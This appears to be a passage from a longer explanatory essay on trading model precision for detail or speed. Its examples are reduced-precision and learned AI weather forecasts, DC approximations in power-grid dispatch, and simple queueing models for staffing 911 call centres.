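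In *Build imprecise supercomputers* (2015), the climate physicist Tim Palmer argued that much of the numerical precision in climate models was wasted. The models typically used boxes about 100 kilometers wide, too large to show individual clouds, so programmers represented clouds with simplified formulas. Errors from those formulas spread to larger scales, and extra digits can't remove them. Moving a number inside a computer takes energy in proportion to its length in bits, so shorter numbers would leave more energy for computing with smaller boxes. Palmer wanted to keep high precision for jet streams and large weather systems and use less for small-scale motions, which take up most of the computing. He was also willing to use chips that sometimes make mistakes, because cutting a chip's power to a quarter might cause errors in fewer than 1% of its steps.

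Palmer had already helped to test this idea on a toy model of the atmosphere, with eight large-scale variables that each interact with 32 small-scale ones. In *On the use of inexact, pruned hardware in atmospheric modelling*, Düben, Joven and colleagues (2014) designed simplified circuits by removing parts that rarely switched or barely affected the result, then simulated the errors these circuits would make. Large parts of the calculation could contain these errors with little effect on the forecasts. But nobody had built the circuits, and a toy model can't show whether a real forecast would tolerate the errors.

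ECMWF tried a milder version on its real forecasts. In May 2021, it switched many calculations to single precision, which uses 32 bits per number, or about 7 digits. ECMWF's *Forecast upgrade innovates on single precision and ensemble resolution* reports that this had a negligible effect on forecasts and freed about 40% of the computing power. ECMWF used the savings to raise the number of vertical layers from 91 to 137 in its ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different starting conditions that shows how uncertain the weather is. If the work grows in proportion to the number of layers, the new ensemble needed about 1.5 × 60% = 90% of the old computing time.

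*IFS upgrade provides more skilful ensemble forecasts* (Rodwell, Diamantakis and colleagues) compares the old and new versions of the IFS over 408 ensemble runs. Many scores for the atmosphere well above the ground improved by 0.5–2%, stratospheric temperature scores improved by 5–20%, and errors in tropical cyclone strength fell. Near the ground, temperature scores were up to 1% worse by day 14, and wind scores were 0.1–0.3% worse.

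This is good evidence that forecasters with a fixed budget can improve their forecasts by giving up exactness in one part of a model to add detail in another. However, the largest improvements were at altitudes far above where most people need a forecast. ECMWF also had to find out which calculations were sensitive to rounding, and it kept double precision for those and for working out the starting conditions.

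### Weather models without the physical equations

A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in decades of past weather, without solving the physical equations. It can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physical model needs a supercomputer. Less exact arithmetic can further reduce the computing power it needs, and *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports that using 16-bit numbers causes a negligible loss of forecast skill. But most learned models still get their starting conditions from a physics-based system, so they can't fully replace it.

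The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned ensemble alongside its physical one since July 2025. ECMWF (2025) reports that the learned ensemble did better on many measures, by up to 20%. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, the learned ensemble was better at predicting temperature near the ground but worse at predicting wind. It has no strict physical constraints, and ECMWF lists cases in which it forecast rain without any cloud.

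The results for hurricanes are similarly mixed. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through early September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of that year's storms better than any other public model. Its five-day errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. For storm strength, it was only about as good as the official forecasts, and the best method combined several models and corrected their biases. In the previous season, ECMWF's learned model had predicted strength less accurately than assuming the historical average would have.

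A more accurate forecast of a hurricane's path isn't always more useful. Lowry explains that the Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials find it hard to plan an evacuation around a forecast that keeps changing. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its early predictions changed far more.

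### Extreme weather

Learned models have more difficulty with extreme weather, partly because they have few examples to learn from. Earlier in 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that physical models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than learned models. Part of the difference arises because the two kinds of model predict different things.

Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34°C or 40°C, and the local record is 39°C. Programmers often train learned models to minimize average squared error. Such a model would forecast 37°C, which has a squared error of 9 in either case, so it would never predict a record despite the 50% chance of one. A single run of a physical model shows one possible outcome, either 34°C or 40°C. If the run is equally likely to show either, whatever the actual high turns out to be, it is wrong by 6°C half the time and its average squared error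 is 18. The physical model scores worse, but it sometimes predicts a record.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, found a similar pattern in real forecasts. The learned models' errors on extremes were mostly misses, while the physical model's were mostly false alarms. The physical model tended to look best when the researchers counted only occasions when a record occurred. That method ignores false alarms, so it rewards a forecaster who predicts records every day. The learned models generally did better on scores that penalized both misses and false alarms.

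An ensemble avoids much of this problem by giving a probability. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with ECMWF's physical one, using heat records on land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, depending on how far ahead it forecast. For Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, the figure was 9–17%. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the learned ensembles still scored better overall for extreme heat.

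This shows that learned models can forecast at least some events beyond the local record, but the study covers only heat and a single year. A temperature that breaks the record in one place may also be common elsewhere in the training data, so the results don't establish how well learned models would forecast weather that is new everywhere.

### The value of a better forecast

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tested whether better forecast scores lead to better decisions. It compared a learned ensemble with ECMWF's physical one on three simulated tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising how much power a wind farm will deliver.

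In one version of the frost task, failing to protect crops from a damaging frost costs 7, and protecting them needlessly costs 3. A farmer should therefore protect the crops if the chance of frost is above 30%. Changing a forecast from 5% to 15% has no effect on the decision, but changing it from 25% to 35% does.

The two ensembles had similar overall scores for temperature, but neither was always better for decisions. For frost 15 days ahead, using the learned ensemble cost up to 15% less for hardy crops and up to 11% more for sensitive ones. For heat 10 days ahead, it cost up to 9% less when only very high temperatures mattered. The differences for wind power were small. These results show that a farmer can't choose between the two ensembles from an overall score. The percentages don't measure actual savings, because Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost figures and assumed that everyone would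 respond perfectly to the forecast.

Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six learned models and one physical model predicted when the monsoon rains would begin in each region of India. They counted false alarms separately, because farmers who plant too early can lose the crop. No model was best on every measure and in every region. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers forecasts that combined two of the learned models. Both models predicted that year's unusual pause of more than two weeks in the monsoon's advance.

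*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) cites randomized experiments in which forecasts changed what farmers did. That change alone doesn't show whether the farmers had better harvests than they would have had with a physical model's forecasts.

### Linear models of power grids

Power grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand without overloading any line. To do this as cheaply as possible, they calculate how much each power station should produce, often every five minutes. The full equations for an alternating current (AC) grid are nonlinear and difficult to solve quickly, so operators use a linear approximation called the DC model, although the current is alternating.

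The DC model assumes that lines lose no power and that the voltage is normal everywhere. It ignores reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work but affects the voltage. The voltage at each point on the grid rises and falls in a cycle, and the power flowing between two points depends on the sine of the angle between their cycles. The DC model also replaces this sine with the angle itself, which adds an error of about 0.5% at 10° and 5% at 30°, about the largest angle in normal operation. The resulting equations are linear, so a computer can quickly find the cheapest plan that satisfies them.

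That plan can't work exactly as calculated. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, proves this by adding up all the power. The DC model sets total production equal to total demand, but real lines always lose some power as heat, so production has to exceed demand. If customers use 1,000 megawatts and the lines lose 20, the DC plan produces 1,000 when the grid needs 1,020. Operators can add the expected losses to demand or have one power station make up the difference, but Baker argues that the plan's voltages and angles would still violate the full equations.

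Grid operators check the plan from the simplified DC model against the full AC equations, adjust it, and repeat until it satisfies them. The money lost therefore depends on these adjustments as well as on the model.

Johnson and Shin (2026), in *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility for Approximate Optimal Power Flow*, estimated the smallest adjustment needed to make each plan work on a set of standard test grids. The plans came from the DC model, two "relaxations" (which replace the full equations with looser conditions that are easier to solve), and a rough solution to the full equations. The table gives the averages, with costs relative to a precise solution to the full equations.

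| Method | Share of generating capacity needing adjustment | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| DC model | 15.6% | 1.10% |
| First relaxation | 17.2% | 0.68% |
| Second relaxation | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Full equations, solved roughly | 6.1% | 0.42% |

For an operator whose power stations cost $10 billion a year to run, 1.10% would be $110 million a year. The relaxations needed slightly more adjustment than the DC model but lost less money, so the size of the adjustment does not reliably indicate its cost.

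The last row is close to a direct test of Simon's two ways to satisfice. A rough solution to the accurate model cost less than a precise solution to the simplified one. An operator benefits only if the rough solution is ready in time, which has become much easier to achieve. Johnson and Shin cite a test in which solving the full equations for a grid with 78,484 connection points took about 16 seconds on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on an ordinary processor. More computing power favors the accurate model here, as it does with the warehouse simulators.

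The DC model still has an advantage when operators also have to decide which power stations to switch on. Adding those yes-or-no choices to the full equations makes the problem much harder, and Johnson and Shin call solving it an open question.

The 1.10% figure is also only an estimate of what real operators lose. Johnson and Shin assume that operators make the best possible use of a small adjustment, so the true loss would be larger if real operators do worse. But they also assume that operators stop adjusting as soon as the plan works, and operators who kept going could reduce the loss.

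### Answering emergency calls

City services can also face deadlines for the analysis itself. The operations researchers Richard Larson and Amedeo Odoni mention a study of 911 calls whose results were due in a month, so the analysts had to use simple models. Larson and Odoni recommend judging a model by how much it helps the decision-maker. If a standard queueing formula is enough to find a good staff schedule, the analysts don't need an elaborate simulation. Larson and Odoni admit they are overstating the case when they add that a model can rank the options correctly even if its predictions are all wrong by the same factor of two.

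A standard formula of this kind, M/M/N, assumes that calls arrive at random, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, and that N operators answer them. Suppose calls last a minute on average and a city can afford one more operator.

| | Night shift | Evening shift |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | 3 | 8 |
| Present number of operators | 4 | 9 |
| Predicted average wait | 31 seconds | 39 seconds |
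| Predicted wait with one more operator | 7 seconds | 12 seconds |

The extra operator saves callers a total of about 71 seconds of waiting per minute at night and 215 in the evening, so the city should choose the evening. If every call actually lasted exactly one minute, the waits and the savings would be roughly half as large on both shifts, and the evening would still be the better choice.

The same error could matter if the city had to meet a fixed standard. With five operators at night, the formula predicts a wait of 7 seconds, but the true wait would be about 4. A city that had promised an average wait under 5 seconds would hire a sixth operator it didn't need.

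Larson and Odoni say that critics too often fault a model for leaving out details of how a service runs, which encourages analysts to include too much. They think analysts should put more of that effort into getting the results used. Their advice is sensible, but the 911 study is weak evidence for it. The study shows that a simple model was practical within a month, but it doesn't show whether a detailed simulation would have led to a better schedule. ECMWF could run its old and new models for the same dates, and Johnson and Shin could solve the same grids in several ways. The 911 analysts didn't have time to build the simulation they would have needed for a similar comparison.
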